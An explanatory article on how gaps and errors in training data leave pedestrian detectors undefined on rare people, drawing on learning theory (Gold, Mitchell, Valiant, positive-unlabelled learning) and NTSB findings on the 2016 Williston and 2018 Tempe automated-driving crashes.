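# How gaps in training examples leave a learned concept undefined on rare inputs: the case of pedestrian detection

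## How a machine learns to recognise a pedestrian

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people on foot in camera images or other sensor data and marking where they are. Cars with automatic emergency braking depend on it, as do automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set limits. Engineers used to design by hand the visual features that detection programs looked for. Today they train a neural network on pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians. The trained network is a detector, a model that marks where it finds objects of given classes in an image or other sensor data. It learns what a pedestrian is from examples alone, without a definition, and those examples may include few or no people in unusual poses, clothing or places.

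In March 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. She was on foot, but an image of her would also contain two wheels and a frame. How would a detector learn to mark someone like her as a pedestrian?

Some datasets have a written rule for people pushing bicycles. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines "person" to include people who push a bicycle or stand beside it with both legs on the same side. Anyone who relies on a device to move, from a bicycle to a wheelchair, is a "rider". The annotators read this rule, but the detector gets only their labels, so the rule has an effect only where the pictures contain people pushing bicycles. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*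 (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) compares driving datasets and lists CityPersons, the set of person labels built on Cityscapes, as recorded by day and in dry weather. Such pictures fit a rule that covers people with bicycles only in daylight as well as they fit one that covers them at all hours.

### From labelled boxes to detections

Training starts with annotators, who draw a box around each pedestrian in each picture and label it, recording a position, a size and a class. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors on CityPersons using the usual steps. They began with networks that others had already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and added layers that estimate each person's centre and height, and a small correction to the position. The training program then ran the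 network on a batch of eight pictures and computed the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the labelled boxes. It adjusted the network's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, then moved on to the next batch, up to 50,000 times. Feifel and colleagues kept the saved version that scored best on a held-out test, which uses examples drawn from the same source as the training examples but kept out of training.

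The network also learns from the boxes what is not a pedestrian. Any part of the picture without a box normally counts as background, and the loss rises if the network marks a person there. A pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked therefore usually becomes an example of background. However, when Cordts and colleagues trained networks to label Cityscapes images pixel by pixel, they left areas marked "void" out of the loss, so the networks' predictions there did not affect training.

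The loss adds up errors over all examples, so common kinds of pedestrian affect it more than rare ones. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, separate two effects. A model generalises better to a group for which it has more examples, and many standard loss functions favour accuracy on the larger group. More examples of the smaller group would help with both problems, while giving its existing examples more weight in the loss addresses only the second.

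A trained detector produces many candidate boxes for a new picture and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software merges or discards boxes that overlap heavily, then ignores any remaining box whose score is below a threshold the engineers have chosen.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with the labelled ones. They divide the area that two boxes share by the area that the two cover together. By the usual convention the boxes match if this ratio is at least 50%. That is fairly lenient: a box of exactly the right size still passes if it sits a third of its width too far to one side. A labelled person without a match is a miss, and a detection without a match is a false alarm. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) gives the formula for the miss rate, the share of people really present that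 a detector fails to mark:

miss rate = number of misses / number of labelled people

The denominator is the number of labelled people, which may differ from the number actually present. If the annotators missed someone, the score does not penalise a detector that also misses that person, but it counts a false alarm against a detector that finds them.

Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) describes how this can produce more correct detections and more false alarms, and possibly fewer misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues show the size of the effect in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), where they ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities at four thresholds. The table includes four of the eight detectors.

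| Detector | Miss rate at threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| YOLOv12-S, without pedestrian-specific training | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

The same model, trained on the same data, can miss one pedestrian in 17 or more than half of them, depending on the confidence threshold that engineers set after training. A high miss rate is therefore weak evidence about the training data unless we know the threshold. The threshold also affects some detectors more than others. Raising it from 0 to 0.75 reduces the share of pedestrians detected by about 10 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and about 56 for YOLOv12-S.

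Feifel and colleagues measured how often 44 pedestrian detectors raised false alarms when set to miss as few people as possible. They looked at clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, roughly the distance a car travelling at 30 km/h needs to stop on a slippery road, with allowances for processing time and a safety margin. Their test pictures contained 348 such people. For each detector, they found the threshold at which it missed the fewest of them, then counted "ghost detections", false alarms with no person nearby. The lowest rate was 0.48 per picture, or about one in every two pictures. Seven detectors still missed one of the 348 people with the threshold at 0.01.

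A low rate of false alarms per image can still mean frequent false alarms, because a camera can take several images a second. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* treats 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of person detection on farms, used a camera that takes 7.5 images a second, at which that rate would produce a false alarm every 1.3 seconds on average.

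Published rankings usually reduce this trade-off to one number, the log-average miss rate. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image. On CityPersons, researchers mostly compute it for a "reasonable" subset, which leaves out people less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35% hidden. Feifel and colleagues object that this subset can exclude a partly hidden person directly in front of the car, while distant people on the pavement dominate the score.

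### From detection to braking

Detection is the first of several stages. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the later stages in its report on the Tempe crash, which involved an automated driving system that Uber was developing. That system combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. When the sensors detected an object, the software tracked it, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

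The software then used the object's class to predict its path. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an object of class "other" as stationary. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

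If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The trade-off that engineers face when they set a detector's threshold can therefore also arise in braking rules that aren't learned from training pictures.

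A failure at any of these stages can harm a person. The detector may produce no box, or a box with the wrong class. The tracker may lose the object. The predicted path may be wrong even when the pedestrian is correctly classified, or the brakes may come on too late. More training pictures could help with the first two failures but would do little about a braking delay.

Missing a pedestrian in one picture also does not necessarily lead to a crash. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) points out that an automated car captures many images of the same pedestrian as it approaches, which may raise its chance of detecting them. If misses were independent, a detector with a 10% miss rate would miss someone in all of five successive pictures once in 100,000 times. But an unfamiliar feature, such as a wheelchair, appears in all five pictures. If that feature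 causes the misses, the extra pictures add much less protection than this calculation suggests.

### Three faults that look alike

Wilson and colleagues complain that industry and researchers use "biased data" as shorthand for several different problems, including unrepresentative samples, inadequate measurements, and training goals that weigh some errors more than others. It is useful to make a similar distinction for rare pedestrians. The data may leave the concept undefined, bad labels may have taught the detector the wrong concept, or the designers may never have asked the system to handle the case.

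Training data leave a concept open where there is a coverage gap, meaning a kind of input that will occur in use but has few or no training examples. Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled the age, means of transport and other attributes of more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets. Children made up about 1% on average, from 0.32% in a Beijing dataset consisting mainly of cyclists to 2.71% in KITTI, a German dataset from 2012. Wheelchair users were absent from two of the six and reached at most 0.09% in the others. The figures for children are probably somewhat low, since annotators marked a child only when the case was clear. Still, Brandão notes that 18% of the French population was under 15 in 2018, and suggests that school hours keep children out of street pictures. In a coverage gap, many rules can fit the training pictures equally well but differ on the missing people, which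 researchers call underspecification. A detector may still work there, since it may, for example, recognise a wheelchair user by the head and shoulders.

Bad labels are a different problem from gaps in the examples, because they train the detector to give a wrong answer instead of leaving the answer undefined. The most common label error is a missing box. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through four widely used datasets again, covering vehicles and other objects as well as people. Expert reviewers then estimated that the original labels had left out 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately set aside as "don't care", and most of the missing objects were small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators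 largely agreed, the missing boxes came to 3.6% of the original number of boxes in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. For pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found label errors in KITTI equal to between 4% and 76% of the 896 original pedestrian labels, depending on how small a figure is counted and how sure the annotators have to be that it is a person.

In other cases, the data includes correctly labelled people whom the designers left out of the task. *nuScenes* (2020), which presents a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, reduces 23 labelled classes to 10 for its detection task by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 labels. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices were removed, so a detector can ignore every wheelchair user and still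 get a perfect score on this task. According to a nuScenes data card, the dataset has 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchairs. Children were also far below the limit and stayed in only because they were merged with adults.

These faults need different checks. Anyone can find the nuScenes omission before training a model by reading the published list of classes. Finding missing boxes takes a second round of annotation. A coverage gap is harder to find. Researchers can count the children in a dataset, but they can't count a kind of pedestrian they haven't thought of. A held-out test offers little help, because it contains about as few examples of a rare kind as the training data do.

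### Why rare inputs matter

Pedestrians can be unusual in a great many ways, because poses, clothing, loads, lighting and places combine. Ignoring a kind of pedestrian that a car meets once in 100,000 encounters would be reasonable if it were the only such kind, but a thousand of them, with no overlap, would together account for one encounter in a hundred.

Examples that combine two uncommon conditions are also much rarer than examples of either one. If 1% of the labelled people are children and a tenth of the pictures show night scenes, about one labelled person in a thousand will be a child at night, and probably fewer, since children go out less after dark. Night is already hard on its own. *nuScenes* reports that three detection methods scored 36% to 58% worse on night pictures than on the full validation set, across all object classes, though it adds that night scenes contain very few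 objects and that poor visibility makes labelling harder.

Collecting more of the same pictures is a slow way to fill the gap. nuScenes has 503 wheelchair boxes, so it would have to grow about twentyfold to reach its own threshold of 10,000.

A fleet of cars meets rare cases every day. If wheelchair users are 0.09% of the people on the street, as in the most favourable of the six datasets, a fleet that passes 100,000 people a day passes 90 of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues likewise argue that small differences in miss rate are important because automated vehicles operate at large scale. Another example is the road where the Tempe crash happened, which had no sidewalk on that stretch and had signs prohibiting crossing. At the NTSB's request, the city counted the people who used about 500 feet of it on one day in June 2018, and found 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists. The investigators warned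 that a nearby concert had probably raised the count, possibly by a lot. But Uber's cars drove that road by day and by night as part of a fixed test loop. It was within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system was designed to work.

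## Why examples alone do not fix a concept: results since 1967

Decades before anyone trained a pedestrian detector for a car, researchers were studying when examples determine a single concept, and what a learner can still get wrong when they don't. Most of this work deals with simpler material than street scenes, such as strings of letters or whole numbers. A concept is then a set of strings or numbers, and the learner has to work out which set the examples come from.

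### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold took up the question in "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967), partly to understand how children learn to speak. Children hear plenty of correct sentences, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's mathematical model of this situation. A language is a set of strings. The learner receives strings from it one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner may change its guess of the language. It succeeds if it settles on the right guess and keeps it from then on, even if it can't tell that it has done so.

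Any single language is easy to learn in this sense, because a learner that always gives the same answer is right about that language. Gold therefore asked which collections of languages one learner can handle, whichever member of the collection it meets. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the proof that some collections defeat every learner. A simple one contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. An opponent who chooses the examples can defeat any learner as follows:

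1. The opponent shows the number 1 over and over until the learner guesses {1}. A learner that never does so fails on {1}, because these are exactly the examples it would see if {1} were the right answer.
2. The opponent then adds the number 2, and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}. A learner that never does so fails on that set.
3. The opponent goes on to add 3, then 4, and so on. A learner that keeps up changes its guess forever. But every positive whole number turns up eventually, so the right answer was the set of all of them, and the learner never settled on it.

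The learner could try to avoid this by guessing "all positive whole numbers" early on. But if the true set is {1, 2}, every later example will fit that guess, so no example will ever show that it is wrong. A guess that is too narrow is easier to correct, because the first example outside it reveals the error.

Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to every learner, including those that prefer simple or narrow rules and those that treat a long absence as evidence, for instance by concluding that a number which hasn't appeared in a thousand examples is not in the set. Explicit negative examples help. If someone also tells the learner which numbers lie outside the set, it can go through the collection in a fixed order and always guess the first set that agrees with everything so far. Each wrong set differs from the true one on some number, and the learner drops it when that number arrives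 with its label.

### When positive examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language L in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller language in the collection also contains. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) puts the condition in one line, where L and L′ are any two languages in the collection and T is the tell-tale of L:

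if T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L, then L′ = L

A learner that has seen all of T can safely guess L. The guess may still be wrong, but it can't be too broad in a way that further examples would never correct, because any other language that contains T also has some string outside L. The learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that their existence alone is not sufficient.

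Every finite collection meets the condition. For each smaller language inside L, pick one string that is in L but not in the smaller language, and these strings form a tell-tale. Some infinite collections also meet it, such as Angluin's pattern languages. Each pattern language consists of all the strings that fit a template, with a non-empty string in place of each variable. A template can't be longer than a string that fits it, so a single example narrows the possibilities to a finite number. Lange and colleagues recount that Daniel Reidenbach eventually proved the collection is no longer learnable for some alphabets if variables may also stand for the empty string.

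One collection that fails the condition resembles a coverage gap. It contains the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025, *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*). Any finite list of examples omits some integer i, so it fits "all integers except i" as well as it fits "all integers". If each integer stands for a kind of person on foot, no finite set of examples can distinguish "all of these are pedestrians" from "all but one of these are pedestrians".

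Charikar and colleagues also considered a learner that may give several guesses and needs only one to be right. Two guesses are enough for this collection. One is always "all integers", and the other is all integers except the first one, in some fixed order, that the learner hasn't seen yet. If the sets may leave out up to k integers, the learner needs k + 1 guesses. This is of limited use to a car, which has to act on one answer.

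Researchers have returned to such variants because of language models. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a learner can produce new, valid strings for every countable collection of languages, even where it cannot identify the language. By analogy, a program could keep producing correct examples of pedestrians without ever settling on the rule that defines them. Extra information can also make identification possible. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions work by Peng and colleagues in which a learner that sees each string along with the steps by which a machine accepts it can identify much broader families of languages. A box around a pedestrian does not include the steps by which someone recognized the pedestrian.

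Johnson thinks Gold's theorem has little bearing on how children learn, because a learner fails by Gold's standard if even one order of examples defeats it, however contrived. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but has no practical effect on calculators. Later results only partly answer this objection. Charikar and colleagues consider examples drawn at random rather than ordered by an opponent. If a collection is unidentifiable in Gold's sense, then for every learner there is still some distribution of examples, possibly also contrived, under which its chance of being wrong does not shrink to zero.

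Another of Johnson's points matters more for training data. Gold allows the learner unlimited time, but children and engineers have to stop at some point. If learning stops after n examples, no learner can be sure of telling apart even two languages that overlap, because all n examples may come from the overlap and so fit both.

### Version spaces and the need for a bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, used the term "version space" for the set of all rules available to a learner that agree with every example so far. Suppose, for example, that a program describes each object by three yes-or-no properties: whether a head and shoulders are visible, whether there are wheels, and whether it is night. This gives eight kinds of object. In the training examples, annotators have labelled people without wheels as pedestrians, and lampposts and parked bicycles as background,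 each by day and by night. The two missing kinds are people with wheels by day and people with wheels at night.

A rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight kinds. The examples determine six of these labels, so four rules fit them. Two of the four assign yes to a person pushing a bicycle at night, and the other two assign no. In general, with u unseen kinds, 2^u rules fit the examples, and exactly half of them assign yes to any given unseen kind. A learner that considers every possible rule and checks only whether it fits the examples therefore has no basis for labeling an unseen kind.

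Mitchell drew the general conclusion in "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations" (1980) that a learner can go beyond its examples only if it has a bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and Desjardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

In the invented case, one possible bias is to consider only rules that list required properties. Only two such rules fit the examples: "head and shoulders visible", and "head and shoulders visible, no wheels". They give different results for anyone pushing a bicycle. A single correctly labelled daytime picture of such a person eliminates the second rule and leaves the first, which also applies at night. Without the bias, the same picture would leave the night-time case open, so a good bias can fill a gap for which nobody has collected pictures.

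A bad bias can prevent a program from learning the right concept. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warn that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept and therefore unable to learn it. For example, a program that can only list required properties cannot express "standing or sitting in a wheelchair", because that requires an "or". They proposed that programs should extend their own description language when this happens.

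A version space also shows which new objects the examples leave undecided. The learner can classify an object if all the rules in the space agree about it, and decline to answer if they disagree. Training a neural network produces only one of the many rules that fit the examples, although engineers can obtain a few others by retraining it with different random seeds.

### An average can hide a subgroup

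Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, required less accuracy than Gold had. The learner only has to find a rule that is nearly right, and it may occasionally fail, but it has to finish in a feasible number of steps. Examples of the concept arrive at random, as often as they occur in nature. For a number h chosen by the user, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produce a rule that wrongly rejects at most a share 1/h of the true examples. With h = 100, the chance of failure and the share of wrongly rejected examples are each limited to 1%. In Valiant's main version, the rule never accepts anything it should reject, so all its errors are misses, and the guarantee limits their average rate.

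Valiant's first algorithm uses positive examples alone. It starts with a rule that nothing can satisfy and drops each requirement that an example violates. In the invented case, a daytime picture of someone without wheels reduces the rule to "head and shoulders visible, no wheels, daytime". A night picture then removes "daytime". The rule keeps "no wheels", and so rejects everyone pushing a bicycle, until the examples include someone with wheels. Valiant's guarantee allows this error as long as such people are rare enough.

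Valiant explains the reason with an urn of marbles of S types. Being 99% sure of drawing at least one of every type, however rare, could take an enormous sample. It takes far fewer draws to be 99% sure that the types still missing make up less than 1% of the marbles. For 50 types, Valiant's formula, 2h(S + ln h) with h = 100, gives about 10,900 draws, after which several rare types may still be missing.

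A short calculation gives the worst case for a subgroup, such as people in wheelchairs. Let p be the subgroup's share of all pedestrians, and let e be the overall miss rate. The overall rate is a weighted average:

e = p × (miss rate in the subgroup) + (1 − p) × (miss rate among everyone else)

The last term can't be negative, so the miss rate in the subgroup is at most e/p, or 100% if e/p is greater than 1. Suppose a detector misses 1% of all pedestrians, and a subgroup makes up 0.5% of them. The detector can miss everyone in that subgroup and add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate, which leaves another 0.5 points for misses among all other pedestrians. With the same overall rate, a subgroup that makes up 10% of pedestrians could have a miss rate of at most 10%.

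The calculation sets a limit rather than predicting what a detector will do, and the limit is very loose for these groups. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the best detector missed 1.2% of pedestrians at its most permissive threshold. If children were 1% of those pedestrians, as they are on average in the six datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined, the detector could have missed every child and still had that overall miss rate. To guarantee from the overall rate alone that a detector misses at most 10% of a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of pedestrians, engineers would need an overall miss rate of 0.05% or lower.

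The guarantee also applies only when the detector is used on examples from the same distribution as its training examples. The detector above misses 1% of pedestrians overall, including everyone in a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of them. On a street where that subgroup makes up 5% of pedestrians, perhaps outside a hospital, it would miss about 5.5% if nothing else changed.

Valiant requires teacher and learner to agree only on "an overwhelming fraction of only the natural inputs", and considers their behaviour on unnatural inputs irrelevant. His illustration is a robot that teaches other robots to recognise elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. He explicitly accepts that the meaning of a concept may vary substantially as it spreads through a population in this way. Ignoring inputs that never occur is reasonable, but the standard also allows errors on rare natural inputs.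 People pushing bicycles across dark roads are so uncommon that a learner can get all of them wrong and still meet the standard.

### When annotators skip people

Gold and Valiant assume that the labels are correct. Street pictures don't meet this assumption, because the regions without a box are mostly background but include some pedestrians the annotators missed. Biologists have a similar problem with protein databases, which list the members of a family but not the proteins that someone has checked and excluded. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to learn from such data under one assumption.

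An example x carries a label only if it is positive and an annotator has marked it. The probability of a label is therefore a product:

p(labelled | x) = p(positive | x) × p(labelled | positive, x)

Elkan and Noto assume that annotators choose which positives to label completely at random. The last factor is then the same number c for every positive example, whatever it looks like, and the formula becomes

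p(labelled | x) = c × p(positive | x)

An ordinary training program, which treats everything unlabelled as negative, learns the left-hand side. Dividing its output by c gives the probability that an example is positive. If annotators mark 80% of pedestrians at random, a region that certainly shows a person gets a score of 0.8 instead of 1. The ranking of regions stays the same, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 corrects the error. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the scores of labelled examples held out of training. They tested this on 500 artificial positive points and 1,000 negative ones, labelling a fifth of the positives. From 20 labelled validation examples, they estimated c at 0.193, where the true value was 0.2.

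The method fails if annotators tend to skip unusual people, because c then depends on x. Suppose they mark 95% of ordinary pedestrians but only 20% of people lying on the ground. If both are clearly visible, a detector that reproduces these probabilities perfectly gives a walker a score of 0.95 and a person on the ground a score of 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the second person. If people on the ground are 1% of all pedestrians, the average value of c is about 0.94, and dividing by it raises their score only to 0.21. A threshold below 0.20 would detect them, but it would also accept blurred shapes of which only about a fifth are people. If annotators never mark people on the ground, the score is zero and no threshold helps.

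More pictures from the same annotators would not solve this, and would only make the detector more certain of the wrong answer.

There is evidence that missing labels in driving data are not random. Most of the unlabelled objects that Penquitt and colleagues found were small, so the chance of a label depended on size. This finding doesn't show whether annotators also skip people because of their pose or clothing. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, a 2025 conference paper, current methods for biased labels either have to estimate the probability of a label for each example or make overly restrictive assumptions. To estimate that probability for a kind of pedestrian that annotators rarely mark, someone has to go back through the data and look for such pedestrians.

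### How far the results apply to modern detectors

Of these results, Gold's theorem applies least directly to pedestrian detection. Most of every picture is background, so detectors see vast numbers of negative examples, and training often corrects a rule that is too broad. With unusual pedestrians, the main worry is that the rule is too narrow. Pictures of lampposts and parked cars don't show whether a wheelchair user is a pedestrian. In Gold's model a later example always corrects a rule that is too narrow, but a detector's training may end without that example because the dataset contains no such person.

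The theorem also needs an infinite collection, but a camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only finitely many pictures, so every collection of rules about those pictures technically passes Angluin's test. This helps little, because the tell-tale has to contain every picture in the set to separate "all of these pictures show pedestrians" from "all but one of them do". Johnson's argument about a limited number of examples still applies, and it works for labelled examples too, because two rules that agree on all the training pictures can disagree elsewhere.

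Mitchell's half-and-half calculation is too pessimistic for neural networks, because they don't treat all rules that fit the training examples as equally good. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so what it learns about a head on the left also helps on the right. Many detectors also start from networks already trained on ordinary photographs, which show people in far more situations than a street dataset does. These biases probably explain why detectors find many people unlike any in their training data. But engineers choose them mainly because they raise average accuracy, and nobody can tell from a network's design how it will classify a person carrying a mattress at night. If the training data and the held-out test contain no such people, neither can show whether the biases lead the network to detect them.

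The e/p limit, in contrast, needs no adjustment, because it is arithmetic and holds for any detector and any training method. To get a tighter limit, someone has to count the misses within the subgroup, which means deciding which people belong to it and finding enough of them in labelled pictures.

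## The Williston and Tempe crashes, 2016 to 2019

A detector can score well overall and still always miss one group, but we can learn only from evidence from the road whether such a gap has contributed to a death. Cars with automated functions record much of what their software does, so crash investigators can sometimes work out which stage failed. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes, near Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and found faults that more training pictures would not have removed. Both crashes look at first like failures of learned recognition because the car failed to brake for something that an attentive driver would probably have seen in time.

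### Trucks that cross the road

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on a four-lane highway west of Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. Autopilot is a driver assistance system rather than an ADS, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The weather was clear, and according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), either driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react.

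The car's records contain no sign that its software detected the truck. Automatic emergency braking was enabled but did not activate. The NTSB concluded that the control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened its own investigation. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), its staff asked a dozen car makers and several major suppliers whether their braking systems could handle crossing traffic. None had designed a system to do so up to model year 2016. The systems of that period were designed for rear-end crashes.

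This limit was known well before the crash. Engineers on a research project sponsored by NHTSA had tried a crossing test and reported in 2011 that the systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all. They excluded such crashes from the project, partly because a system that braked to prevent them might also brake for no reason. After the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path.

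The main fault was therefore that the designers had never required the system to handle the case. A gap in the training examples followed from that choice. The camera's processor classified vehicles using a large dataset of rear views, and NHTSA adds in a footnote that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in this dataset. The dataset may have contained no side views, which would leave them undefined, or it may have contained some marked as things to ignore. Either way, adding side views of trucks would not have been enough, because the car braked only if camera and radar agreed, and the radar's designers had built it to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

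A classifier could get a perfect score on a held-out test drawn from the same rear views and still ignore every crossing truck, so such a test could not have revealed the problem. The track test and the manufacturers' answers revealed it.

Tesla's manual described automatic steering as intended for roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, where nothing should cross, but the software did not restrict it to those roads. The road where the crash happened had intersections and private driveways, yet Autopilot's road data listed it as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The system could therefore encounter crossing trucks, even though it was designed for roads without them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

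The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was active on that trip. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, because the systems had performed as designed.

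On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and it criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to suitable roads. Trucks crossing a highway are far more common than people carrying mattresses at night, so this kind of crash probably happened again more because of the task chosen for the system and the roads where it was used than because of a shortage of possible examples.

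### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Tempe crash is more relevant to the problem of rare pedestrians, because Uber intended its system to recognise people on foot. It is one of only two completed cases in the NTSB's list *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, as updated in April 2026. Federal inquiries into Ford crashes in 2024 and into Waymo's cars have followed.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was walking across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue with a bicycle at her left side. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. A Volvo XC90 with Uber's developmental automated driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar produced the first entry, and lidar produced the rest.

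| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
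| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision path |

The system detected an object at the woman's position 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and tracked it until the crash. But it never classified the object as a pedestrian. A test that checked only whether the system had detected something there would have counted this as a success rather than a miss.

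Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for the woman kept her out of the car's way. At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane. The software classified her as "other", predicted that she would stay where she was, and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer make that manoeuvre, and the software detected an emergency.

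### How each change of class erased her movement

The software predicted the path of each object it tracked from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. If the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position does not show which way an object is moving, so the prediction then depended only on the class. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this design. One possible reason is that a change of class may mean the software has confused two nearby objects, so the old positions could belong to the other one.

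The software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, which left it little history for predicting her path. Even at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, when the classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. It assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, but the goal did not fit someone pushing a bicycle across the road.

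Measurements in the NTSB's report suggest that her movement alone was enough to estimate roughly when she would reach the car's lane. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the median. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median. She had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. The lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she would reach the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The system recorded her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

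A straight line through two of her positions would thus have predicted the collision while the car was still 243 feet away, without the software having to classify her. The car needed roughly 140 feet to stop within Uber's braking limits, so no rule about emergencies would have applied.

The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", because it had not identified them and so their likely direction of travel was unknown. Many unidentified objects beside a road stay where they are, and a car would brake constantly if its software predicted that each of them would move. But under this rule the software ignored an "other" object until it was already in the car's path, which is too late if the object is a person walking towards that path.

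The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing there. It could predict a crossing from measured speed only for objects it had classified as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

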